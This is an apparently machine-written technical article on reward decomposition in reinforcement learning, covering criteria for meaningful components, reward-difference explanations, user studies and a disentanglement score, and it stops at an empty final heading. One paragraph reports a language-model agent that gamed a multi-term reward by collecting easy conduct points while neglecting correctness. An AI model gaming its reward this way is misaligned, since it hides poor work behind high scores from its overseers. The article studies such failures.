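# Non-triviality and independence as criteria for interpretable reward decomposition

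## What is a reward decomposition, and when is it trivial?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward usually arrives as one number per time step, even when several unrelated things produce it. A game score may go up when the player picks up a coin or defeats an enemy, and a robot's reward may combine progress toward a target with a penalty for using energy. A reward decomposition is a set of component rewards that sum to the original reward, and the hope is that the components separate these sources.

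Researchers use reward components for different purposes. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) trains a separate value estimate on each component to speed up learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses components to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses them to find faults in agents under development. Such explanations and diagnoses are only as good as the components they rest on, and infinitely many sets of functions sum to any given reward, most of which explain nothing. Two criteria for finding the useful sets recur in the literature. Non-triviality requires every component to carry information about the task,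 and independence requires the components not to duplicate one another.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which contains everything relevant to what can happen next. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The value function gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π:

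V^π(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s, π]

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. An optimal policy makes the value as large as possible.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moves up or down a vertical corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving through the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving down has an action value Q of 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell, because each additional step from the reward multiplies the value by γ. Moving up from the middle cell has a value of only 0.73, because the agent then has to come back. The optimal policy takes the action with the larger Q in every cell, so it always moves down.

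### What the sum leaves open

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, attach reward to the state alone, which shortens the notation without changing anything that matters here. A decomposition into n components is then

R(s) = R₁(s) + R₂(s) + … + Rₙ(s) for every state s.

Each Rᵢ is a reward function in its own right, with its own values and its own optimal policy.

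This equation does not determine the component rewards. With m states and n components, there are n × m unknown rewards but only m equations, one for each state's known total, so (n − 1) × m numbers are free. We can choose the first n − 1 components arbitrarily and set the last to the total minus their sum. In a 5 × 5 grid with one state per square and two components, there are 50 unknowns and 25 equations, which leaves 25 numbers free. Collecting more data on the total does not help, because the count already assumes that the total is known exactly in every state.

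An agent's good performance is also no evidence that the components of its reward mean anything. For any fixed policy, the action values split in the same way as the rewards, Q^π = Q₁^π + … + Qₙ^π, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same for weighted sums. This identity holds for every decomposition, including absurd ones, so if the component values are accurate, an agent that acts on their sum will choose the same actions under every decomposition.

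### A catalogue of bad decompositions

The failures are easy to see in Monster-Treasure, a small grid world that Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) built in *RD2* to test a method for learning reward components. An agent moves around a grid that contains a treasure chest and a wandering monster. The state consists of six numbers, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. Finding the treasure gives a reward of +2, and running into the monster gives −2. The learner observes only the total. If the agent reaches the treasure and hits the monster in the same step, the total is 0, the same as in a step where neither happens.

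The intended decomposition has one component for the treasure and one for the monster. The table lists it with four others that Lin and colleagues discuss. Each cell gives the two component rewards, and every pair in a row sums to the same total.

| Event | Total | Intended | All in one | Equal split | Cancelling | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | f, −f | 0, 0 |
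| Treasure only | 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 + f, −f | 1, 1 |
| Monster only | −2 | 0, −2 | −2, 0 | −1, −1 | −2 + f, −f | 0, −2 |
| Both | 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | f, −f | 1, −1 |

If one of two components contains the whole reward, that component is just the original reward, and the other is zero in every state. The zero component does not depend on any feature of the state, and it cannot guide behavior because every policy receives a total of zero from it.

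In the equal split, both components are non-zero, but each is half the total, so both depend on the agent, the monster and the treasure. Halving a reward does not change which policy is best for it, so an agent that maximizes one half also maximizes the other. Grimm and Singh give the equal split and the all-in-one split as examples of valid but uninteresting decompositions, because neither encodes anything beyond the original reward. As the bottom row of the table shows, anyone who knows the total can work out both components of either split without looking at the grid. Neither split can therefore distinguish a step in which nothing happened from one in which the agent met treasure and monster together, although the intended split can.

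The cancelling decomposition takes any function f of the agent's position, adds it to the total reward to get one component, and uses −f as the other. For example, if f is −1 in a far corner of the grid and 0 everywhere else, the second component gives a reward of 1 for standing in that corner, which the task never rewarded, and the first component subtracts that reward. The second component is nonzero and contains information, but only about the agent's position, which the first component already depends on. Because f cancels in the sum, it can be any size, even much larger than the real rewards.

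One can block this by construction, as Grimm and Singh do by computing each component as a fraction of the total reward. The fractions lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the components must be zero wherever the total is zero, which leaves no room for an f. In Monster-Treasure, though, this would also rule out the correct components. When the agent meets both objects at once, the total is 0, so both components would have to be 0 instead of +2 and −2.

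Leakage is probably the hardest of the four to notice. Half of the treasure reward is in the monster component, and the other half stays in the treasure component. The treasure component looks clean because it responds only to the treasure, though at half strength. But the monster component now also depends on the treasure's position, and a person reading it would conclude that something about the monster is occasionally worth +1. The best policy for the monster component avoids the monster and heads for the treasure, so it also collects the treasure component's reward.

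Moving half of the treasure reward into the monster component is one case of moving a share λ, where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the decomposition is the intended one, and at λ = 1 the monster component is the entire reward and the treasure component is zero. The components add up to the full reward at every λ, so a learner can move gradually from the intended decomposition to the trivial one without ever getting the sum wrong.

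### The two criteria in words

Grimm and Singh propose that an interesting decomposition should come as close as possible to meeting two criteria. Each component should be non-trivial (their example of a trivial one is the zero component), and the policy that is best for one component should not obtain another. They call components that meet the second criterion independently obtainable, and suggest thinking of them as separate resources that an agent can gather in the world. In Monster-Treasure, the equal split and the split with leakage fall short on independence because an agent pursuing one component picks up some or all of the other. The all-in-one split falls short on non-triviality.

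Whether the cancelling split counts as non-trivial depends on the definition. The component −f qualifies if "non-trivial" means only "not zero everywhere". The more useful definition requires a component to carry information about the task, which rules out a reward for standing in an arbitrary corner.

Independence has more than one meaning in this literature. Grimm and Singh define it in terms of policies and the rewards they collect. Lin and colleagues instead use only the features that each component depends on: every component should draw on some information that the others do not, and the components together should draw on as little as possible. The intended split in Monster-Treasure does well on both counts even though both components need the agent's position, so requiring components to share no features would be too strict.

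### Given and learned components

How much these criteria matter depends on where the components come from. In much work on reward decomposition, a designer supplies them. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent sends its Q-values for the available actions to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest summed Q-value.

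This arrangement can fail even with sensible components, and the same problem recurs wherever components have policies of their own. Suppose that the upper exit of Murphy's corridor also gave a reward of 1, and that each exit had its own subagent. If the subagents learn by Q-learning, each estimates values as if it alone would choose all later moves. In the bottom cell, leaving is worth 1 to one subagent and 0 to the other, for a sum of 1. Moving up is worth 0.81 to both, because each subagent's estimate assumes the agent will later reach that subagent's exit. The sum is 1.62, so the arbitrator moves up. In the top cell the same arithmetic sends the agent back down, and it never leaves. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw something close to this in a grid world, where an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Russell and Zimdars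 show that the problem disappears if the subagents use Sarsa, a learning rule that evaluates the action the whole agent actually takes next. The value of a component thus depends on which policy the agent follows, and the identity Q^π = Q₁^π + … + Qₙ^π can be relied on only when all the terms share one policy.

Van Seijen and colleagues also designed their reward components by hand. In their fruit-collection task, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid eats five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations, and each location has its own component. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost has one. They wanted each component to depend mainly on a small number of state variables, so that its values would be easy to learn. With the decomposed reward, their agent scored 25,304 points on Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 15,693 for the human baseline. That agent also had a good deal of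 other built-in knowledge about the game, so the fruit task gives clearer evidence for decomposition itself. In that task, the decomposed learner clearly beat a standard learner that used the same network.

In engineering, the components are still usually given. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the reward in the simulator Lunar Lander as already a sum of terms for landing, crashing, engine use and several aspects of a steady descent, so they only had to expose the terms to the learning algorithm. *SLAC* (2025) treats such sums as natural for difficult robotics tasks. When the code does not return the terms separately, a language model can extract them. The prompt in *TalkToAgent* (2025) supplies the source code of a reward function and asks for a version that returns each component separately, with a short name for each.

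*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language-model agent with a reward that is a weighted sum of five hand-written terms, one for correct answers and four for good conduct, such as grounding claims and avoiding redundant steps. This reward improved behavior compared with rewarding correctness alone. But the model could earn each term independently of the others, so it could collect the easier conduct points while neglecting correctness. Separating components in this way may make them easier to interpret, but it also makes them easier to exploit.

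These designers didn't have to worry much about the cases listed above. Nobody writes a zero component on purpose, and a term for crashing tracks crashes because someone wrote it to do so. A term may never become active in practice, or may overlap with another, but its designer gave it a meaning that one can check against the code.

A learned decomposition has no such anchor, because the learner is given only the total reward and must construct the components. Grimm and Singh's work takes this approach, as do *RD2* and *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. The obvious training signal is the squared difference between the observed total and the sum of the predicted components. Every decomposition in the table reduces that error to zero, so the error alone gives no basis for choosing the treasure-and-monster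 split over an empty one. All three papers therefore add terms to the training objective that make bad splits less likely but don't rule them out. Grimm and Singh's objective discourages zero components, for example, but they report that some of their training runs still produced them.

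## What does a decomposition explain, and what is lost when a component is zero?

An agent that has learned action values picks the action with the largest value, so its choice can always be explained by saying that it expected more reward from that action than from the others. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) called this "the trivial explanation" and proposed comparing actions by type of reward instead. Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the method in 2019. A numerical example shows what a reader loses when a component is zero.

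### From reward bars to a minimal explanation

The explanation uses the action value of each component, written Q_c(s, a) for component c. Plotting these values gives the agent's reward bars, with one bar per component for each available action. The bars for an action add up to its total Q-value.

Erwig and colleagues use the example of an agent that has 100 steps to collect fruit from fixed places in a grid, where random lightning strikes can kill it. They split the reward into nine types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In a certain state, the total Q-values show only that moving right is best, while the bars for each reward type show which fruits the agent stands to gain by moving right and how much risk of lightning it accepts.

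Nine bars for each of four actions are a lot to read, so the next step is to compare two actions at a time. A reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts the bars of one action from those of the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) for every component c.

A positive Δ_c is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. The Δ_c values add up to the difference between the total Q-values of a₁ and a₂.

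A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens this list to the reasons that settle the matter. Juozapaitis and colleagues define it in four steps, for a case where the agent prefers a₁:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage d of a₁.
2. Take positive differences, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds d. These form the set MSX⁺.
3. Subtract the smallest member of MSX⁺ from the sum of that set. The result, v, is the advantage that would remain if one reason were missing.
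4. Take negative differences, from the largest down, until their sizes add up to more than v. These form the set MSX⁻, and they show why a₁ needs every reason in MSX⁺.

When Erwig and colleagues compared moving right with moving up, the disadvantages of moving right totaled 0.20, and three fruits with a combined advantage of 0.22 outweighed them. When they compared moving right with moving left, a single fruit with an advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough to outweigh the disadvantages in the vast majority of cases.

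If a₁ has no disadvantages at all, Juozapaitis and colleagues intend both sets to be empty, which signals that a₁ is at least as good in every respect. (Read literally, their formula would still put one reason in MSX⁺, because it requires a sum strictly greater than zero.)

### One choice under five decompositions

Suppose an agent in a grid with treasure and monsters can go left or right. Going left has a treasure value of 5 and a monster value of −4, for a total of 1. Going right has a treasure value of 2 and a monster value of −0.5, for a total of 1.5, so the agent goes right.

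The table gives the bars for this choice under the intended decomposition and the four bad ones from Monster-Treasure. In the cancelling row, F_L and F_R are the expected discounted sums of the arbitrary function f after going left and right, respectively, and D is F_R − F_L. The leakage decomposition moves half of the treasure reward into the monster component.

| Decomposition | Left | Right | RDX (right minus left) |
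|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 5, −4 | 2, −0.5 | −3, +3.5 |
| All in one | 1, 0 | 1.5, 0 | +0.5, 0 |
| Equal split | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| Cancelling | 1 + F_L, −F_L | 1.5 + F_R, −F_R | 0.5 + D, −D |
| Leakage | 2.5, −1.5 | 1, 0.5 | −1.5, +2 |

Under the intended decomposition, the RDX shows that the agent gives up 3 units of treasure to avoid 3.5 units of monster penalty. The MSX has the monster in MSX⁺ and the treasure in MSX⁻. The RDX also shows that the decision is close. If monster penalties were a fifth smaller and the agent's later behavior stayed the same, the monster advantage would shrink from 3.5 to 2.8 and going left would be better.

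When one component is zero, the RDX contains only that zero and 0.5, which was already available from the total Q-values. A reader could not tell from this that treasure and monsters favored different actions, or how the choice would change if monsters mattered less.

The equal split also gives no information beyond the total, but it looks more informative because both bars are non-zero. Neither difference is negative, so by MSX logic, going right is better in every respect. The two components therefore appear to agree, even though the agent faced a trade-off.

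The all-in-one split also gives the shortest possible explanations, because each one cites a single component. The short MSXs that Erwig and colleagues found are therefore useful only because the reward types were meaningful to begin with. Searching for the decomposition with the shortest explanations would lead to the trivial one.

Cancelling components can be outright misleading. As long as left and right lead to different futures, a suitable f can give D any value, so the RDX can be any pair of numbers that adds up to 0.5. With D = 10, it is +10.5 and −10, which looks like a difficult trade-off. With D = −3.5, it is −3 and +3.5, the same as in the intended decomposition, even though the second component has nothing to do with monsters.

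Leakage is less damaging here. The differences keep their signs and the MSX is unchanged, though the bars make the trade-off look smaller than it is. The one visible sign of leakage is the monster component's value of +0.5 for going right, which is impossible for a component made up only of penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues caught a real error this way. In Lunar Lander, some agents had large positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high velocity. They traced the problem to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. They could tell the values were wrong only because they knew what each component was supposed to measure.

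### Which policy the bars describe

Even a well-chosen set of components gives misleading bars if the values assume behavior that the agent will not follow. Three learning algorithms for component values differ on exactly this point. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r_c from component c and arrives in state s′, each algorithm moves Q_c(s, a) toward

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′).

They differ only in the choice of the next action a′.

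| Algorithm | Next action a′ | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for component c alone | A different policy for each component |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | The agent's behavior during training |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the largest sum over all components | The trained agent's policy |

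Van Seijen and colleagues developed HRA, and Russell and Zimdars developed the Sarsa-based method that Juozapaitis and colleagues call drSARSA. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's component values converge to the correct ones for the optimal policy when the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action, under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

HRA's bars explain why the agent pushed against a wall below the treasure. Collecting the treasure would have ended the episode. The bars for every other move included a large value for gold, because HRA computed the gold values as if the agent would fetch the gold afterward, which it never did. In Lunar Lander, HRA agents crashed on purpose, and an RDX from just before a crash showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting.

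Such bars correctly explain an HRA agent's choice, because the agent chooses by adding up the values they show. They are wrong as forecasts of what the agent will collect. Someone debugging the agent may want to know how it chose, but a user who reads a gold bar as "this agent is about to get gold" will be mistaken.

Van Seijen and colleagues accepted that HRA's summed values would generally not lead to an optimal policy. They also tried a variant that evaluates every component under a random policy, and it did better than the standard version on their fruit-collection task. In this variant the bars add up to a correct total, but only for an agent that moves at random.

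The problem with drSARSA is milder. Its values include the harm the agent suffered from its random exploratory moves, which stop after training. Reducing exploration during training is not a good fix, because an RDX also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that, on a small grid, neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA came very close to the true component values, while HRA was far off.

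### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The designers split the reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (images highlighting the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Participants predicted each move before seeing it and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

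Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars gave better descriptions than people who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped some participants find a flaw in the agent. It had learned by drSARSA and had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training, so its bars showed heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars.

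Participants did less well at predicting the agent's moves. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over time. At one decision point, everyone in the group with only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much weight the agent gave to its own health. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants complained of too much information. The reward bars seem to have helped people describe the agent's goals, but not reliably predict its next move.

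*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber et al., 2022) reports two online studies, one with a highway-driving simulator (127 participants after screening) and one with Ms. Pac-Man (159 participants). The researchers trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right lane, and asked participants which of two reward components each agent prioritized. Participants saw moments from the agent's behavior, chosen either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments where the choice of action matters most. Half of the conditions showed these moments as short videos, and the other half showed them as still images with reward bars.

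Reward bars improved accuracy in both studies. With random moments, the difference was significant in the highway study (p = 0.014) and clearer in the Ms. Pac-Man study (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to reward bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants with bars answered more accurately than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but did not report more confidence or satisfaction.

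There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward decomposition, since participants had to rank the same components that the bars displayed. Their agents also used HRA, so the bars showed the numbers used to make each choice, but those numbers were not reliable forecasts.

One of the highway agents shows that a zero component can be informative. Apart from a penalty for crashing, which all the agents shared, this agent was rewarded only for being in the rightmost lane. Its components for speeding up and changing lanes were zero by design. A reader can learn from a zero bar labeled "speed up" that the agent gets no reward for speeding up, but only because of the label. If a learning algorithm produces an unnamed component that is zero everywhere, the component doesn't refer to any behavior, so a reader learns nothing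 from the zero.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation that splits expected reward by time step instead of by type. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from each of four kinds of explanation. With four goals to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 34.9% of the time when they saw the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. They did best with videos of the agent in similar situations, at 53.0%.

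The time-step explanation succeeded mostly on the goal of losing a life, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Splitting reward by time produces non-zero parts that add up correctly, but a positive number at step 12 looks much the same whether it comes from a dot or a ghost. The result therefore isn't evidence against reward bars, which Towers and colleagues did not test. It does suggest that a decomposition is informative because it shows the type of reward, not just because it contains several numbers.

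Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track how often they were right, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped. Towers and colleagues also cite a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

All the evidence for reward bars comes from components that designers chose and named. Anderson and colleagues labeled their bars with phrases like "Enemy Fort Destroyed", and Septon and colleagues used similarly plain labels. Components that an algorithm learns from the total reward have no names and may mix several sources, and neither study shows that people would benefit from them. Both studies also showed participants the bars themselves rather than an RDX or MSX, so they did not test whether those shorter forms help non-experts.

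### Current practice and components written by language models

Reward decomposition is still the usual way to explain an action by the rewards an agent expects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Ten of them explain actions in terms of reward, and eight of those use reward decomposition. Several combine bars or RDXs with other kinds of explanation. In one example, an RDX compares two speeds for a robot working alongside a person, across four types of reward. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, calls reward decomposition promising and introduces drQ, RDX and MSX alongside other methods. Saulières describes the method as splitting a reward into comprehensible types, which makes comprehensibility part of the definition rather than something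 to test afterward.

Language models can now do some of the designer's work. In *TalkToAgent*, which answers questions about a trained controller in ordinary language, they split the reward code into named terms. The test case is a system of four connected water tanks, where the controller uses two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. The reward is the negative sum of three terms: the squared error in each lower tank's level and the squared change in the pump settings. These terms correspond to three understandable goals, two for water levels and one for smooth control.

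*TalkToAgent* gets component values by simulating what happens after the current action and recording each reward term at every time step. This splits the expected reward by both type and time. The method requires a simulator, but it avoids the problem with HRA because the simulated future follows the trained policy. When asked what the controller was trying to achieve at one moment, the system answered that the controller was mainly correcting the level in the second tank, accepting some control effort to do so.

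The names in such a decomposition are easy to check against the code. The experiments with *TalkToAgent* measured how accurately the system chose an explanation tool and how reliably it wrote alternative control policies, but not how often the language model splits a reward correctly. A second language model reviews the generated code, but its instructions cover only the alternative policies. An automatic test could easily check whether the new terms add up to the original reward, but a decomposition that put the whole reward in one term and zeros in the others would also pass.

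## Why are non-triviality and independence both required?

Checking that the components add up to the original reward cannot rule out a trivial split, so Grimm and Singh score a decomposition by the reward an agent collects when it pursues each component separately. Their score has one term for non-triviality and one for independence. Neither term is enough alone, and in some environments the trivial split outscores the intended one even with both terms.

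### Own values and cross-values

Write πᵢ for the optimal policy of component i, which is indifferent to the other components, and Uᵢ(π) for the expected discounted sum of component i under a policy π, averaged over starting states. The own value of component i is Uᵢ(πᵢ), the amount of i that an agent collects while pursuing i. A cross-value is Uᵢ(πⱼ) for two different components, the amount of i that an agent collects while pursuing j. With two components, there are four such values:

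| | Amount of component 1 | Amount of component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues component 1 | U₁(π₁), own value | U₂(π₁), cross-value |
| Agent pursues component 2 | U₁(π₂), cross-value | U₂(π₂), own value |

Grimm and Singh add up the two kinds of value separately and take the difference:

J_nontrivial = the sum of all own values Uᵢ(πᵢ)

J_independent = the sum of all cross-values Uᵢ(πⱼ), where i ≠ j

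J_disentangled = J_nontrivial − J_independent

J_independent is confusingly named, because it is large when the components are *not* independent. A good decomposition should have a large J_nontrivial and a small J_independent. Grimm and Singh call one decomposition more disentangled than another if its J_disentangled is larger. Their general definition also weights every value. They set all the weights to 1 in most of their theory, but chose different weights for their experiments to make zero components less common.

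The number of cross-values grows quickly with the number of components. Eight components have 8 own values and 56 cross-values. Estimating these values requires running each component's policy from the same starting state, so the method needs an environment that can be reset to chosen states. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* criticizes the method for this requirement because most environments can't be reset this way.

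Two rewards are independent in this sense if an agent can pursue either one without collecting the other. This differs from statistical independence, and correlations in an agent's experience can be misleading. Suppose a path forks, with one reward at each end, and an agent picks a side at random. The two rewards have a perfect negative correlation in its records, because getting one always means missing the other. Yet the agent can get either one without the other, so they are independently obtainable. Now suppose that a machine behind a single door tosses two coins and gives a separate reward for each one that lands heads. Among agents that go through the door, the two rewards are uncorrelated. But the best policy for either reward is to go through the door, so an agent pursuing one collects just as much of the other on average, and the rewards are not independently obtainable.

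### A fork, where the score works

The first test is the fork, where going left ends the episode with a reward A of 1, going right ends it with a reward B of 1, and stopping at the start earns nothing. This example and the corridor below are not from Grimm and Singh's paper. Both use equal weights and no discounting so that the values are easy to check by hand.

| Decomposition | Own values | Cross-values | J_nontrivial | J_independent | J_disentangled |
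|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B separate | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal split | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All in one | 1 and 0 | 0 to 1, and 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With separate components, the agent pursuing A goes left and gets no B, and the agent pursuing B goes right and gets no A. In the equal split, each component gives a reward of ½ at either end, so every agent gets ½ from the component it is pursuing and ½ from the other, and the terms cancel.

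The all-in-one split has a range of scores because every policy is optimal for a zero component. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this point about inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. An agent pursuing the zero component might stop at once and collect nothing, which gives a score of 1. It might also go left or right and collect the other component's full reward of 1, which gives a score of 0. If it chose among the three options at random, the average score would be ⅓.

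The score also penalizes leakage here. Suppose a share λ of A's reward moves into the component for B. For any λ below 1, the agent pursuing the B component still goes right, and the agent pursuing the A component still goes left. The A component's own value falls to 1 − λ, and the agent pursuing it also earns λ from the B component. The score is therefore 2 − 2λ.

Grimm and Singh's grid world has 5 × 5 squares with a reward in each corner, and an agent that reaches a corner moves to a random square. When they learned two components, each covered the corners in one half of the grid. With three, one component covered the top two corners and the others covered one bottom corner each. With four, each component covered one corner. These groupings are desirable because an agent heading for one region has little reason to visit another.

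### Each term alone

Minimizing J_independent alone would not rule out zero components. No policy can collect reward from a zero component, so in a two-way all-in-one split, the only cross-value that can be positive is what the zero component's arbitrary policy collects from the full component. In the fork, if that policy stops at once, J_independent is 0, the same as for separate components. With non-negative components, 0 is the lowest possible value, so the trivial split is optimal by this measure.

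Maximizing J_nontrivial alone does not rule out overlap. Let V* be the value of the best policy for the total reward. Each component's own value is at least the amount of that component this policy collects, and those amounts add up to V*. J_nontrivial is therefore at least V* for every decomposition, and it is exactly V* for both the all-in-one and equal splits. Separate components score higher than V* only if pursuing them separately yields more total reward than pursuing everything at once. This happens in the fork, where V* is 1 because an agent can take only one exit, while two separate agents can collect a total of 2.

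J_nontrivial can fail to distinguish between decompositions. Suppose rewards A and B lie one behind the other in a corridor, each is worth 1, and the agent can stop at any time. Walking to the end collects both, so V* is 2. This walk is also optimal for any component that is a non-negative mixture of A and B. J_nontrivial is therefore 2 for the separate components, the equal split and the all-in-one split.

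Subtracting J_independent penalizes the equal split more heavily as the number of components grows. When n components each hold a fraction 1/n of the reward, their own values add up to V* and the n(n − 1) cross-values add up to (n − 1)V*. The score is therefore (2 − n)V*, which is zero for two components and −6V* for eight. An all-in-one split can still reach its best possible score, V*, with any number of zero components, provided their policies collect no reward. Subtracting cross-values therefore reliably penalizes duplicated components, but it penalizes empty ones only if their policies happen to collect reward.

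### How the two terms are linked

Grimm and Singh prove a lemma that makes the relation between the terms clearer. Let T be the total reward that all the component policies collect when an agent follows each of them in turn, T = V(π₁) + … + V(πₙ). With all weights equal to 1,

J_nontrivial + J_independent = T.

The proof uses the table of own values and cross-values, in which each row describes one policy. Adding up the entries in the row for πⱼ gives the total reward that πⱼ collects, V(πⱼ), because the components sum to the original reward. Adding up the rows then gives T. The own values in the table sum to J_nontrivial and the cross-values sum to J_independent, so J_nontrivial + J_independent = T. If all the weights equal some other constant, both sides are multiplied by that constant.

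Two other ways of writing the score follow:

J_disentangled = 2 J_nontrivial − T = T − 2 J_independent.

If the policies stay fixed while the components change, T stays fixed too. Any increase in the own values then lowers the cross-values by the same amount, so the two criteria are equivalent. They differ only because changing a component can change its optimal policy.

When the score is written as T − 2 J_independent, the penalty for a zero component in the fork appears in T. J_independent is 0 for both the separate components and the all-in-one split with an idle second policy. T is 2 for the separate components, whose policies each collect a reward, but 1 for the all-in-one split, whose second policy collects none. The penalty is therefore the reward that the idle policy doesn't collect, and it isn't directly connected to how informative the component is about the task.

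With non-negative components, J_independent cannot be below zero, so the score cannot exceed T, which in turn cannot exceed nV*. Without that restriction, the score has no upper limit. In the fork, suppose one component gives 1 + M on the left and 1 − M on the right, while the other gives −M on the left and M on the right, where M is a large number. They still add up to the correct total of 1 at each end. J_nontrivial is 1 + 2M and J_independent is 1 − 2M, so the score is 4M, which grows without limit as M increases. This is the cancelling decomposition again, and here it scores higher than every sensible one. Computing each component as a fraction of the total, as Grimm and Singh do, is therefore essential to their objective.

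### A corridor, where a zero component wins

In the corridor, separate components cannot be fully independent. An agent pursuing B has to pass A and always collects it, which gives a cross-value of 1. An agent pursuing A has nothing more to gain once it has A, so stopping there and walking on to B are both optimal. The score is 2 − 1 = 1 if it stops and 2 − 2 = 0 if it walks on.

If one component holds both rewards, its own value is 2 and the zero component's is 0. If the zero component's policy stops at the start, there are no cross-values and the score is 2, higher than any score the separate components can achieve. If that policy walks past A and stops, the score is 1, and if it goes to the end, the score is 0.

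To avoid relying on a convenient choice of policy for the zero component, suppose that in both decompositions an agent with nothing left to gain moves on to the next reward with probability p and otherwise stops.

| Decomposition | J_nontrivial | J_independent | J_disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B separate | 2 | 1 + p | 1 − p |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All in one | 2 | p + p² | 2 − p − p² |

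The all-in-one split scores 1 − p² more than the separate components. The two tie only at p = 1, when indifferent agents always keep walking. At p = ½, the all-in-one split scores 1.25 and the separate components score 0.5.

The objective rewards non-triviality but does not require it, because J_nontrivial is a sum and a large own value for one component can make up for an own value of zero in another. In the corridor, emptying a component leaves J_nontrivial unchanged, because the other component gains exactly what the emptied one loses. Emptying it also removes an otherwise unavoidable cross-value.

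Requiring every own value to exceed a small threshold would rule out a zero component, but not a nearly empty one. Suppose that indifferent agents stop (p = 0) and that a share λ of A's reward moves into the component for B. The own values are then 1 − λ and 1 + λ. The agent pursuing B collects the remaining 1 − λ of A's component on its way, and the agent pursuing A collects the λ that moved into B's component. The score is 2 − (1 − λ) − λ = 1 for every λ below 1, and it jumps to 2 at λ = 1. A component that keeps 1% of A's reward therefore passes a low enough threshold and gets the same score as one that keeps all of it.

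### When independence is possible

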